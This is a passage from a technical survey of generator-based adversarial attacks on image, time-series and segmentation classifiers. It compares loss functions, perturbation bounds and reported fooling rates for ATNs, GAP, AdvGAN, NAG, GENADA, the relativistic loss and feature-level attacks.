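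Baluja and Fischer report some evidence of the same effect. They tested one generator's images on four MNIST classifiers not used to train it. Few of the images fooled these classifiers, but when one did, the original digit ranked second 82% to 89% of the time, compared with about 97% on the classifier used in training. They attribute the high rates on the other classifiers to how little the images had changed. Reranking may then account for only the remaining ten percentage points or so, although the few images that fooled the other classifiers are probably unrepresentative.

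Giving the generator more information about the classifier also helped keep the original class in second place. Baluja and Fischer added the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer to the generator's input. At β = 0.010, the share of successful attacks that left the original class in second place rose from 91.7% to 94.5% for the fully connected design, and by two to three points for the other two. The attack success rate changed little overall, although it rose from 61.8% to 68.1% for the convolutional design.

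The ranking of classes isn't preserved when attacks are applied in series. In one experiment, each image passed through all ten generators in turn, with each generator altering the output of the one before. If the order had been preserved, the classifier would have ranked the most recent target first and the previous target second. It didn't, because each generator had trained only on clean digits and could erase the small changes made by the previous one. The attacks worked surprisingly well, with 741 of 1,000 images fooling the classifier at every step, but most of them were no longer recognisable by the ninth step.

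The ten generators each attacked the same 1,000 clean images, and only 283 images (28.3%) fooled the classifier for every target. This is still more than the roughly 18% expected if successes were independent, given the design's 82.5% success rate and nine targets that need an attack (the tenth is the digit's own class). Failures therefore seem to cluster on particular images, as one would expect if a single β is too large for some digits but not for others.

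### Results on ImageNet

For each target class, Baluja and Fischer trained five generators against Inception ResNet v2. Three produce whole images, an approach they call adversarial autoencoding, and two produce perturbations. Base-Deconv, which reuses the classifier's first layers, appears in both forms.

A perturbation generator computes

g(x) = tanh(x + G(x))

where G is the network itself. The tanh function keeps pixel values between −1 and 1, but it also reduces contrast. A pixel of 0.9 comes out at about 0.72 even if G adds nothing. An exact copy of the input therefore requires G to undo the tanh, so this design is a little further from the identity mapping than it looks.

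The table gives the share of 1,000 validation images that the classifier assigned to the target class after the attack.

| Generator | Output | Parameters | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Deconv | Perturbation | 3.4 million | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Conv-FC | Perturbation | 233.7 million | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Base-Deconv | Whole image | 3.4 million | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
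| Resize-Conv | Whole image | 3.8 million | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Conv-Deconv | Whole image | 12.8 million | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

Base-Deconv gives the clearest support for Baluja and Fischer's preference for whole-image generators, because it does better on every target when it produces a whole image. The overall comparison is less clear because it depends heavily on the results for the volcano target. On the other three targets, Conv-FC averages 81.4%, higher than Resize-Conv (70.5%) and Conv-Deconv (70.2%).

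The volcano failures are surprising because volcano was the only class the researchers used to choose the settings. They searched over the learning rate, α and β in short runs of 1,600 steps, and settled on α = 1.5 and β = 0.01 for every architecture and target. With these settings, the whole-image generators did very well on volcano, but one of the two perturbation generators succeeded on only two images in a thousand and the other on none.

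An identity mapping would produce scores like these. So would a strong perturbation that pushed photographs towards another class, because the table counts only photographs labelled as volcanoes. Training could also have stalled for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Baluja and Fischer don't explain the failures, and they don't report the size of these perturbations or the classifier's labels. They trained each combination only once, so it isn't clear whether a second run would also have failed.

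Both perturbation architectures added almost the same pattern to every photograph, but the patterns from the two architectures were quite different, even for the same target. The faint soccer ball described earlier came from Conv-FC, and the researchers think its last layer is responsible. That layer has separate weights for every pixel and colour channel, so it can produce a fixed picture in a fixed place.

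Reranking gives each photograph its own desired output, yet a single perturbation pattern was often enough to lower the loss across images. Varying the target from image to image therefore does not guarantee that the perturbation will vary too.

The whole-image generators adapted their changes to the photograph. For the target zebra, one made the lines on the tarmac beneath a space shuttle darker and more irregular, a bit like stripes. Another attack put a few orange dots on a dog's face, which was enough for the classifier to label the photograph a volcano. Baluja and Fischer noticed that these generators tended to avoid changing smooth areas such as the sky and instead altered areas with fine detail, where the image distance would be high even without an attack.

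### Would a one-hot target do just as well?

With a one-hot target, an exact copy is also not a perfect solution, and in the one-pixel example this target pulled the output away from the clean image more strongly. Reranking is supposed to achieve the same success rate with less distortion, but Baluja and Fischer never trained a generator with a one-hot target for comparison. They tried several values of α on ImageNet, but reported results only for 1.5.

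No later test seems to train the same generator both ways. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) come close in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*. They train ATNs to alter sensor and heart recordings, and argue that a one-hot target would lose the order of the classes and the option of adjusting α to reduce distortion. However, they keep α at 1.5 for all 42 datasets and vary only β, from 0.1 down to 0.00001.

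Reranking needs the classifier's full list of probabilities, but some classifiers return only a label, and others, such as nearest-neighbour methods, have no probabilities to return. Karim and colleagues get around this by training a second network to imitate the classifier and reranking that network's output. A one-hot target needs only the name of the target class, although an attacker would still want the imitation network for its gradients.

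Karim and colleagues also found a failure similar to the one on volcano. On the Trace dataset, three of their four attacks produced no adversarial examples when the target was class 1. The same three attacks produced 9, 3 and 1 when the target was class 2. They say that classes that resemble each other are easier to swap, and that different settings could have produced more examples. The target class evidently matters a good deal under this loss, whatever caused the failure on volcano.

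The closest thing to a controlled test comes from per-image attacks, where Zhang and Wu compared two losses on the classifier's output within the same kind of optimisation. The Carlini-Wagner loss depends only on the gap between the target's logit and the largest other logit. The other loss is the KL divergence between a complete target distribution and the classifier's output. With random targets on the ResNet-50 classifier, both methods succeeded every time after 1,000 steps per trial weight. The average L2 perturbation was 0.472 with the full distribution and 0.516 with the Carlini-Wagner loss. After only 30 steps, the difference was much larger, at 0.696 and 1.273, with almost identical success rates.

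Specifying the whole output can reduce distortion, but this is weak support for preserving the clean order, because Zhang and Wu's distribution doesn't preserve it. They give the target class a logit of 10 and every other class a small logit based on how similar its name is in meaning to the target's. If those small logits were all zero, the target's probability would be about 0.96, so the distribution is much closer to one-hot than to Baluja and Fischer's 0.6 and 0.4. Zhang and Wu's attack also searches for a suitable penalty weight for each image, which removes much of the harm that a demanding target output can do, just as raising β did in the one-pixel example.

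*PGN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses reranking in a generator that attacks game-playing agents. These agents estimate a Q value for each possible action, which is the future reward they expect from it, and choose the action with the highest value. The generator alters the screen image so that the agent prefers the action it had rated worst. Li and colleagues set the reranking factor to 10 and repeat the argument that keeping the order allows a small perturbation. They also trained untargeted generators without reranking, but judged them too weak to compare further. This doesn't test reranking either, because the untargeted generators also had a different goal and loss.

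The formula can also fail with Q values, which, unlike probabilities, can be negative. If the largest Q value is negative, multiplying it by 10 makes it smaller, so the target action would not rank first unless the attacker shifted the values beforehand.

A direct test on MNIST would take fairly little compute. It would train one design with α = 1.5, α = 10 and a one-hot target, sweep β for each, and compare the success rates at equal average distortion. Comparing them at the same β would be misleading, because the stronger pull of the one-hot target would increase both the success rate and the distortion.

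### When second place is a drawback

Keeping the original class second is only useful if the attacker wants the output to look ordinary. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label" (2020)* proposes a stricter fooling rate that counts an attack as successful only if the original label falls below rank K. With K = 1 this is the usual fooling rate. With K = 2 or more, an attack that matched Baluja and Fischer's desired output perfectly would score zero. Zhang and Wu raise a related concern that systems using a classifier's top five labels would still have access to the correct one.

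### What the distance penalty leaves open

The reranking function specifies the classifier's desired output but doesn't limit how far the image can move. How far it moves depends on β, the architecture and the image, and even a small Euclidean distance doesn't guarantee a natural-looking result. Baluja and Fischer suggested that a discriminator might make the images more realistic. Xiao and colleagues independently developed that idea in AdvGAN, and contrasted it with combining reranking and an L2 penalty. Some later work keeps the ATN name and measures attacks under a fixed limit on the change to the image. *ReFace (2022)*, for example, uses ATNs against face recognition systems and caps the change to any pixel value at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

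## Bounding the perturbation and dropping the distance penalty

Baluja and Fischer's loss penalises every change to the image, and the success of their attack depends heavily on the weight of that penalty. The alternative is to put a hard limit on the size of the perturbation. The attacker chooses a budget ε, builds the generator so that it cannot exceed ε, and trains it on the output-space loss alone:

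minimise Σ L_Y(f(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss does not penalize changes to the image within the bound, so copying the input does not lower it, and there is no β to tune. Poursaeed and colleagues designed Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP) this way. They objected that Baluja and Fischer's perturbations, which have no fixed bound, might be large enough to detect.

With a distance penalty and k = 12, descent on the earlier one-pixel classifier stalled near the clean image. Suppose the attacker drops the penalty, caps δ at 1.2 and minimises the negative cross-entropy for the original class. The initial slope is only 0.00007, but the loss keeps falling as δ grows, so descent eventually reaches the cap, where the target class has a probability of 0.92. With a cap of 0.9, descent would also reach the cap, but the attack would fail because the decision boundary is at a distance of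 1.

A hard limit can also make the perturbation larger than necessary. If the loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more wrong, nothing in the loss favors a perturbation smaller than the limit, so the generator may change an image by 10 when a change of 3 would have been enough.

### Ways to enforce the limit

GAP multiplies the generator's raw output u by min(1, ε/‖u‖). If ε is 10 and the largest value in u is 25, the factor is 0.4, and a pixel with a raw value of 5 changes by 2. If the largest value is 4, the factor is 1 and u is unchanged. Poursaeed and colleagues describe the result as having a fixed norm, but their formula only sets a maximum, so an output of zero remains possible. Once the norm of u exceeds ε, scaling u up has no effect, and training can only improve its pattern.

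Clipping limits each pixel separately, so with a limit of 10, a change of 25 becomes 10 and a change of 5 stays at 5. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), the generator produces a whole image with no limit on the change, and a projection step brings it back to within ε of the clean image before it goes to the classifier. With clipping, a pixel beyond the limit gets no gradient, because a small change in its raw value doesn't change its clipped value.

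A smoother option is δ = ε · tanh(u), which keeps every pixel's change below ε. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) uses it, and so does *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017), whose generator produces universal perturbations. Tanh is steepest at zero. At u = 3, where the change has reached 99.5% of ε, the slope is about 1% of its value at zero. Unchanged pixels therefore get the strongest gradient, which helps prevent an identity mapping, but a pixel that moves too far in the wrong direction early on is slow to come back. Baluja and Fischer used tanh to limit the pixel values rather than the change.

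Hayes and Danezis raise the limit during training. They multiply the raw output by a factor ω, which starts at about ε/(10‖u‖), so the first perturbations use about a tenth of the budget. Whenever the training loss stops improving, they increase ω, up to ε/‖u‖. They don't explain why they start small, but it may make the generator learn an effective pattern before larger perturbations are allowed.

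They also keep a distance penalty of 4 times the norm of the scaled perturbation. If they recompute ω for every output, the norm depends only on the schedule, so the penalty is a constant and doesn't affect training. If they hold ω fixed between increases, the penalty still pulls the perturbation towards zero.

Hayes and Danezis noted that GAP and NAG have no distance term and compared both with their own method on ImageNet, with an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. On the classifier VGG-19, they list 84.6% for their own method, 80.1% for GAP and 83.8% for NAG. On Inception v1, the figures are 80.9%, 79.2% and 90.4%. These results don't favour either including or omitting the distance term, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the NAG figures match its published fooling rates, while Hayes and Danezis measure their own attack by the classifier's error rate, which for their VGG-19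 is about 29% even without an attack.

### Always spending the whole budget

With rescaling, clipping or tanh, a generator can still output zero. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) prevents this when attacking time-series classifiers. It trains the generator with ε · tanh(u) but replaces tanh with the sign function at inference, so every value in the series moves up or down by exactly ε. It can't use the sign function in training because the function's slope is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient would reach the generator.

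| Method | Perturbation | Can it be zero? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | u · min(1, ε/‖u‖) | Yes | At most ε |
| Clipping | Each value of u limited to between −ε and ε | Yes | At most ε |
| Tanh | ε · tanh(u) | Yes | Below ε |
| Hayes and Danezis, with ω recomputed for each output | ω · u | No | Set by the schedule |
| GENADA at inference | ε · sign(u) | No | Exactly ε |

The two "No" entries ignore the unlikely case of a raw output that is exactly zero everywhere.

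The sign function discards the relative sizes that the generator learned. A value that tanh would have moved by 1% of the budget moves by all of it, so at inference the classifier may receive a perturbation very different from those in training. This could sometimes help the attack. In the linearised formula from earlier, a heavy distance penalty makes δ tiny but leaves it roughly proportional to Jᵀ(r − y), so it has the same signs as a targeted gradient step. Taking the signs would turn this near-identity mapping into a full-strength FGSM attack. If the signs were arbitrary, the attack would probably fail, and measuring the size of δ would no longer show that the generator had learned nothing useful.

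Baronov and colleagues tested GENADA on three two-class datasets, with three classifiers for each. With a budget of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data, the fooling rates ranged from 18.5% to 97.3%. The lowest rate was for an LSTM, a recurrent network, on PowerCons, so using the full budget doesn't guarantee success. GENADA had a higher fooling rate than ten-step I-FGSM in three of the nine cases, although its figures are the best across several generator architectures. Baronov and colleagues don't compare tanh and sign at inference on the same generator, so the contribution of the sign function is unknown.

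The iterative version applies the generator T times and moves each value by ε/T each time. Steps in opposite directions cancel, so the total change to a value can now be less than ε. On PowerCons with the LSTM, this version still raised the fooling rate from 18.5% to 67.4%.

A third version learns to imitate I-FGSM perturbations that the researchers compute once and store. It minimises the squared distance to the stored perturbation, plus an optional penalty α‖δ‖². For a single example, the best output is the stored perturbation divided by 1 + α, so α = 1 would halve it. Even without the penalty, the generator can shrink its output. If the stored value is +ε in 60% of cases that the generator can't distinguish and −ε in the other 40%, the best output is the average, 0.2ε. This version keeps tanh at inference because the stored perturbations contain intermediate values that a sign function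 could not reproduce.

Baronov and colleagues also prove that a trained generator comes close to the best attack within the budget, under assumptions that include the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the training loss to be nearly optimal wherever its gradient is small. The proof therefore assumes, rather than shows, that training won't stall on a flat classifier.

### What the logarithm does in GAP's losses

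Removing the penalty doesn't make a saturated classifier any less flat, so the choice of output-space loss still matters. Poursaeed and colleagues use the logarithm of the cross-entropy H for a particular class:

- untargeted: −log H(true class), or alternatively log H(least likely class)
- targeted: log H(target class)

The least likely class is the one with the lowest probability on the clean image. Training lowers each loss, which reduces the probability of the true class or raises that of the chosen class.

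Poursaeed and colleagues say only that the untargeted loss gave good results. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, suggests why it might. Let p be the probability of the true class, so that H = −log p. The slope of −H with respect to the true class's logit is 1 − p, which is just 0.001 when p = 0.999. For −log H, the chain rule divides this slope by H:

(1 − p) / (−log p)

At p = 0.999, the denominator is 0.0010005 and the slope is 0.9995. As p approaches 1, the numerator and the denominator shrink together, so the slope stays close to 1.

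NAG uses −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class the classifier predicted for the clean image. The slope of this loss is p. The table compares the three.

| p | Slope of −H | Slope of −log H (GAP) | Slope of −log(1 − p) (NAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

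With plain cross-entropy, training concentrates on images the classifier already gets badly wrong. GAP and NAG concentrate on images on which the attack still fails, and NAG gives the others almost no weight. In the one-pixel example, the logarithm raises the initial slope from 0.00007 to 12, and descent with a fixed step size reaches the boundary in about 1/13,000 as many steps.

This only works if the logarithm is taken before averaging over a batch. Suppose a batch contains one image with p = 0.999 and another with p = 0.01. Averaging the two logarithmic losses gives the first image a slope of 0.5, but taking the logarithm of the average cross-entropy reduces that slope to 0.0002. The logarithm also doesn't help if rounding has made p exactly 1, because H is then zero.

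In a targeted attack, the same formula applies to the target class, which usually starts with a low probability. If that probability is 0.001, plain cross-entropy already has a slope of 0.999, and taking the logarithm reduces it to 0.14. The derivation therefore supports using the logarithm only in attacks that push the true class down. Poursaeed and colleagues report no results with plain cross-entropy for either kind of attack.

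They found that the least-likely-class loss performed about as well as the true-class loss, which is plausible because neither gradient vanishes on a confidently classified image. On Inception v3, a loss based on logits worked best. Hayes and Danezis use the log probability of the original class minus that of the strongest other class. This equals the difference between the two logits, because softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum. They used the logarithm because one class usually dominates the classifier's output.

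Even with a steady gradient, some images are harder than others. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Hayes and Danezis found that their generator first learned to fool the classifier on images where the target class was already close in probability to the leading class. It took longer on images where the leading class was 1,000 to 10,000 times as probable as the target, a logit gap of about 7 to 9.

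### GAP's results

Poursaeed and colleagues measured fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives their untargeted results under L∞ limits on the scale from 0 to 255. The Inception classifier is Inception v3.

| Classifier | Per image, ε = 7 | Per image, ε = 10 | Per image, ε = 13 | Universal, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 83.7% |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% | 80.1% |
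| Inception | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 82.7% |

Raising the budget from 7 to 13 increases the fooling rate by more than 20 percentage points on both VGG networks, so a fooling rate is hard to interpret without its budget.

On VGG-16 at ε = 10, the generator that takes each image as input does slightly worse than a single universal pattern. It could have matched the universal result by ignoring its input and producing that pattern every time, so training must have failed to find the best solution. Poursaeed and colleagues observe that these generators came to produce simple patterns that work for most images.

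Adapting the perturbation to each image helps much more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. Across ten randomly chosen target classes on Inception v3, with ε at 10, universal perturbations reached the target 52.0% of the time on average, and image-dependent ones 89.1%.

With an L2 limit of 2,000 instead, GAP's universal perturbations had fooling rates of 93.9% on VGG-16, 94.9% on VGG-19 and 79.5% on ResNet-152. An earlier iterative method had reached 90.3%, 84.5% and 88.5%, so GAP did better on the VGG networks and worse on ResNet-152. A perturbation at this limit, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, would change each colour value by about 5. But an L2 limit allows large changes in a small area, and one of GAP's perturbations contained a bird-like pattern in the top left corner. Under the L∞ limit, the generator spread its changes across the whole image.

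The same losses work for semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators to make a segmentation network output a fixed label map for photographs of city streets. At ε = 5, the network gave 79.5% of pixels the desired label with a universal perturbation and 87.0% with an image-dependent one. At ε = 20, both figures were above 97%.

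These experiments show that a generator can work well without a distance penalty, but they don't include the same generator with one.

### AdvGAN's hinge and its loss comparison

Xiao and colleagues made a more direct comparison on MNIST. Their AdvGAN keeps a distance term but makes it zero near the clean image. The full loss is

loss = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

where G(x) is the perturbation and c is a limit that the attacker chooses. The last term is a hinge. With c = 2 and β = 1, a perturbation of length 1.5 costs nothing and one of length 2.5 costs 0.5, while an ordinary L2 penalty with the same weight would cost 1.5 and 2.5. Below c the hinge has no slope, so it doesn't pull the perturbation towards zero. Above c it acts as a penalty and not as a strict limit, because the generator can exceed c if the rest of the loss falls by enough.

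L_adv is the Carlini-Wagner loss, which here drops to zero as soon as the target class leads. L_GAN comes from the discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real:

L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x)))

The discriminator is trained to raise this value and the generator is trained to lower it. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.

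The generator was trained with three different losses and could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| L_adv + L2 penalty | 86.2% |
| L_adv + hinge | 91.1% |
| L_adv + hinge + discriminator | 98.3% |

Replacing the L2 penalty with the hinge removed about a third of the failures. One likely reason is that L_adv stops contributing once the target class leads, leaving only the L2 penalty, which pulls the image back to the decision boundary. Training images end up only just across it, so a small error can leave a new image on the wrong side. The L2 penalty can also hold the perturbation at exactly zero because it isn't squared, as explained earlier. The hinge causes neither problem while the perturbation's L2 norm is below c.

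Xiao and colleagues call the L2 version similar to Baluja and Fischer's objective, but the L2 version lacks the reranked target output, so the 86.2% result doesn't test reranking.

The L2 penalty also had a single fixed weight of 1. Lowering β greatly improved Baluja and Fischer's success rates on MNIST, so a lower weight might have closed some or all of the gap here too. The pixel limit was the same for all three losses, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how much of it each generator used. If the L2 version made smaller perturbations, that explains part of its lower success rate. The experiment shows that a hinge can outperform an L2 penalty at one setting, but it is weaker evidence of how the two compare when each has its best weight.

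### Whether a discriminator helps

The largest improvement in the comparison came from the discriminator, even though L_GAN is another loss that an identity mapping satisfies. If a generator copies its input, its images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and even a perfect discriminator can do no better than chance at telling them apart. L_GAN must therefore have improved the success rate in some way other than by penalizing copies.

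A discriminator may give a low loss to large changes as long as the result still looks like handwriting, while an L2 penalty depends only on the length of the change. Xiao and colleagues noticed that some of their perturbations emphasized the original digit's strokes. They don't test whether this explains the higher success rate.

Poursaeed and colleagues, by contrast, report that adding a discriminative loss to GAP's fooling loss made the results worse, but they give no figures. They mention this when discussing universal perturbations, which are easier for a discriminator to detect because it can learn to recognise one repeated pattern. A universal perturbation also can't follow the strokes or edges of each image. AdvGAN succeeded with image-dependent perturbations of simple digits, so both results may be right.

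Xiao and colleagues also tested realism on ImageNet photographs, with pixel changes of at most 0.01. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original and an altered photograph and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered version in 49.4% of 500 comparisons, about what guessing would produce. But the small limit alone may explain this result, since a change of 0.01 is hard to see whatever its pattern, and the study did not test images from a generator trained without a discriminator.

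### Preventing a single repeated pattern

A bounded generator trained only to fool a classifier can settle on one effective pattern. Mopuri and colleagues wanted many different universal perturbations for each classifier, partly because variety makes adversarial training more useful. Their generator takes ten random numbers as input and should turn different numbers into different patterns. The loss combines the fooling term with a diversity term:

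loss = −log(1 − p) − λ · d(f(x + δ), f(x + δ′))

Here δ and δ′ are two perturbations from the same batch, and d is the cosine distance between the classifier's probabilities for the same image with each perturbation. If the generator always produces one pattern, δ and δ′ are identical and d is zero, its worst possible value. This includes the case where every perturbation is zero, so the diversity term also penalises an identity mapping. But its gradient vanishes there, like that of the squared difference discussed earlier, so the fooling term must first move the generator away from the identity mapping.

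Mopuri and colleagues varied the weight λ in attacks on ResNet-50 that changed each pixel by at most 10. They measured diversity as the number of labels needed to cover 95% of the classifier's predictions on the altered images.

| λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Success falls somewhat as diversity increases, and it falls much more sharply at λ = 10. The loss still needs a weight, but the weight now balances success against diversity instead of against closeness to the clean image. Mopuri and colleagues used λ = 1 for their main results. They didn't include a generator with λ = 0, so the table doesn't show how much diversity the random input would produce by itself.

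Hayes and Danezis provide some evidence on that question, because their generator also starts from random numbers but has no diversity term. They compared pairs of its perturbations with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. On ImageNet, the score never rose above 0.8 during training and the average squared difference between the patterns kept growing, so the patterns were similar but not the same. This variety had little effect on the attack's success. On CIFAR-10, a generator with one fixed random input produced error rates within one percentage point of the ordinary version's on all three classifiers.

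## Attacking internal features, output differences and class distributions

GAP and AdvGAN train their generators on one source classifier's final output for the altered image. An unseen model's class boundaries may lie elsewhere, so a perturbation that exploits the source classifier's boundaries may have no effect on it. Several later methods therefore train the generator on something that models are more likely to share, such as the features in a middle layer or the outputs typical of a class. Like GAP, they limit the size of the perturbation and have no distance penalty. Some of their losses have a strong gradient when the generator returns a copy of its input, while others have none.

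### Cross-entropy on the change in the logits

The smallest departure from GAP is the relativistic loss, mentioned earlier, which *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* uses to train a generator. If a holds the clean image's logits, a′ the altered image's logits and y is the label, the loss is

RCE = −log( e^(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ e^(a′ₖ − aₖ) )

and training raises it. The paper's objection to plain cross-entropy is that it ignores the classifier's response to the clean image. A generator trained on the difference should learn a signal that depends less on the kind of images in its training data.

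Let rᵢ be the softmax of these differences. The slope of the loss with respect to the altered image's logit for class i is

rᵢ − [i = y]

where [i = y] is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Plain cross-entropy has a slope of the same form, with the altered image's probability p′ᵢ in place of rᵢ.

Now suppose the generator returns its input. Every difference a′ₖ − aₖ is zero, so with K classes every rᵢ equals 1/K, and the slope becomes

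1/K − [i = y]

For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the slope is −0.999 for the labelled class and 0.001 for each of the others. The clean logits no longer appear in the formula, so the slope is the same however confident the classifier is. The paper gives the general formula but doesn't work out this case.

A classifier with three classes shows the contrast with plain cross-entropy. The slopes below are for an exact copy of the input.

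| Class | Clean logit | Clean probability | Plain cross-entropy slope | Relativistic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled class | 8 | 0.9972 | −0.0028 | −0.667 |
| Second | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.333 |
| Third | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.333 |

The relativistic slope for the labelled class is about 240 times as steep. Plain cross-entropy mostly raises the second class, because it is already the most likely wrong class, while the relativistic loss starts by raising both wrong classes equally and later favours whichever has risen more. Raising both could help the attack transfer to a model with a different runner-up, but the paper doesn't test this.

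These slopes reach the generator only if the logits respond to the pixels. Using logits also matters because applying the loss to differences in probability would bring back the vanishing gradient of a saturated classifier. The paper first describes the classifier's output as class probabilities, then switches to logits in its derivation.

For the labelled class, the relativistic gradient is stronger than the plain one whenever the classifier ranks that class first on the clean image. The paper claims that it is always stronger, even on images the classifier already gets wrong, but there it can be weaker. With two classes and a probability of 0.1 for the correct one, the slope at the clean image has a size of 0.9 for plain cross-entropy and 0.5 for the relativistic loss. An attacker can avoid this case by using the classifier's own prediction as the label, which the method allows.

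For targeted attacks, the paper's loss is the sum of two cross-entropies, one for the target class on the altered image and one for the true class on the clean image. The clean image and the classifier are both fixed, so the second term gives the generator no gradient, and the targeted loss as written is equivalent to plain cross-entropy for the target class.

The main controlled test trains one generator per loss for untargeted attacks, each on about 80,000 paintings with ResNet-152 as the source model. The table gives their fooling rates on ImageNet photographs.

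| Unseen model | Plain cross-entropy | Relativistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.2% | 87.0% |
| VGG-19 | 79.0% | 85.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.5% | 75.2% |

The gain is 7 to 9 percentage points on every model. The paper doesn't state a perturbation limit for these results, but it reports the same two VGG figures elsewhere under an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale.

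This test covers one source model and one alternative loss. The paper doesn't compare against GAP's −log H, which also keeps a slope close to 1 on a confidently classified image. The improvement could therefore come from comparing the two sets of logits or from avoiding a saturated gradient.

### Pushing mid-level features apart

Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), stop using the classifier's output altogether. They pass the clean and altered images through the source model as far as layer ℓ and maximise the squared distance between the two sets of activations:

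L_feat = ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)‖²

They argue that a loss based on the classification boundary overfits to the source model and its data, while the middle layers of different networks detect similar features. To support this, they generated images that strongly activate individual filters in several convolutional networks. Filters near the input responded to colours and edges, while those near the output responded to objects and were more specific to the task. Filters in the middle layers responded to textures that looked similar across architectures. A perturbation that disrupts these responses in one network should therefore disrupt them in another, damaging the information that reaches the later layers.

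Nakka and Salzmann compared their loss with GAP and the relativistic method, using the same generator architectures and an L∞ limit of 10. The table gives fooling rates for generators trained on ImageNet, averaged over the four models other than the source model.

| Source model | GAP | Relativistic loss | Mid-level features |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
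| Inception v3 | 88.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 62.6% | 66.3% | 83.0% |

Every method had a fooling rate of at least 96.5% on the source models. With VGG-16, the feature loss reached 99.3%, slightly below GAP's 99.9%. Fooling rates differ far more between losses on unseen models than on the model that supplied the gradients, which supports the argument about overfitting.

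The relativistic loss improves on GAP by only about 3 points on average here. When the training images were paintings, its advantage on unseen models was about 11 points with ResNet-152 as the source model and about 15 with VGG-16. With the other three source models, the two methods were within about a point of each other. The earlier test used ResNet-152 and paintings, a favourable combination for the relativistic loss.

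*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports a fooling rate of 99.8% for the relativistic loss on its source model VGG-16, compared with GAP's published 80.8%. But GAP reached 99.9% in Nakka and Salzmann's experiment, so most of this gap probably came from differences in the generator or its training rather than from the loss.

Transfer is harder when the source model was not trained on ordinary photographs. The relativistic paper trained generators through ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. With comics as the training images, the generator fooled VGG-19 on 48.5% of ImageNet photographs, while random noise under the same limit fooled it on 23.6%. Nakka and Salzmann ran a similar test with several sets of training images. Their feature loss averaged 68.5%, compared with 59.0% for GAP and 50.0% for the relativistic loss, which was meant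 to handle such changes of domain.

The feature loss doesn't always give the best results. With Inception v3 as the source model and paintings as the training images, a generator trained with it fooled ResNet-152 on 88.2% of photographs, compared with 96.4% for one trained with the relativistic loss.

Middle layers contain no class labels, so the perturbation can also affect models built for other tasks. Nakka and Salzmann applied their generators to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. Without an attack, the detectors' mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, was 62.7. With generators trained on ImageNet and a perturbation limit of 16, it fell to 14.5 under GAP, 14.4 under the relativistic loss and 9.3 under the feature loss.

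### The starting point and the choice of layer

Like any squared difference, the feature loss has zero gradient when the generator returns its input unchanged. Nakka and Salzmann's generator starts well away from that point because it produces whole images. Clipping brings its first outputs to within 10 of the clean image, and no distance penalty then draws them closer. Their protection against copying the input therefore depends on the starting point and the lack of a distance penalty, whereas the relativistic loss has a nonzero gradient even at an exact copy.

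Nakka and Salzmann found that attacking the earliest layers required larger perturbations, while attacking the last layers worked well on the source model but transferred poorly to other architectures and data. They tried about five blocks of layers in each network and chose a middle layer, such as the first convolutional layer of the fourth block in VGG-16. For a given source model, the same layer worked best on every target they tested, so an attacker wouldn't need to repeat the search for each target.

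That search still gives the feature loss an advantage, because GAP and the relativistic method have no layer to tune. If the researchers chose the layer by its results on the target models, the reported rates are somewhat optimistic. The best layer may also depend on what the source model learned. By their numbering, the researchers attacked layer 8 of the DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, but layer 12 of the one trained on chest X-rays.

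A squared distance doesn't specify which features should change. The generator learned repeating patterns that strongly affected a few filters and suppressed or had little effect on the rest. The patterns resembled the textures those filters respond to. Similar filters in VGG-16 and SqueezeNet reacted to similar patterns. This is direct evidence for the proposed explanation, but only for the networks the researchers examined.

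### Matching the outputs of a target class

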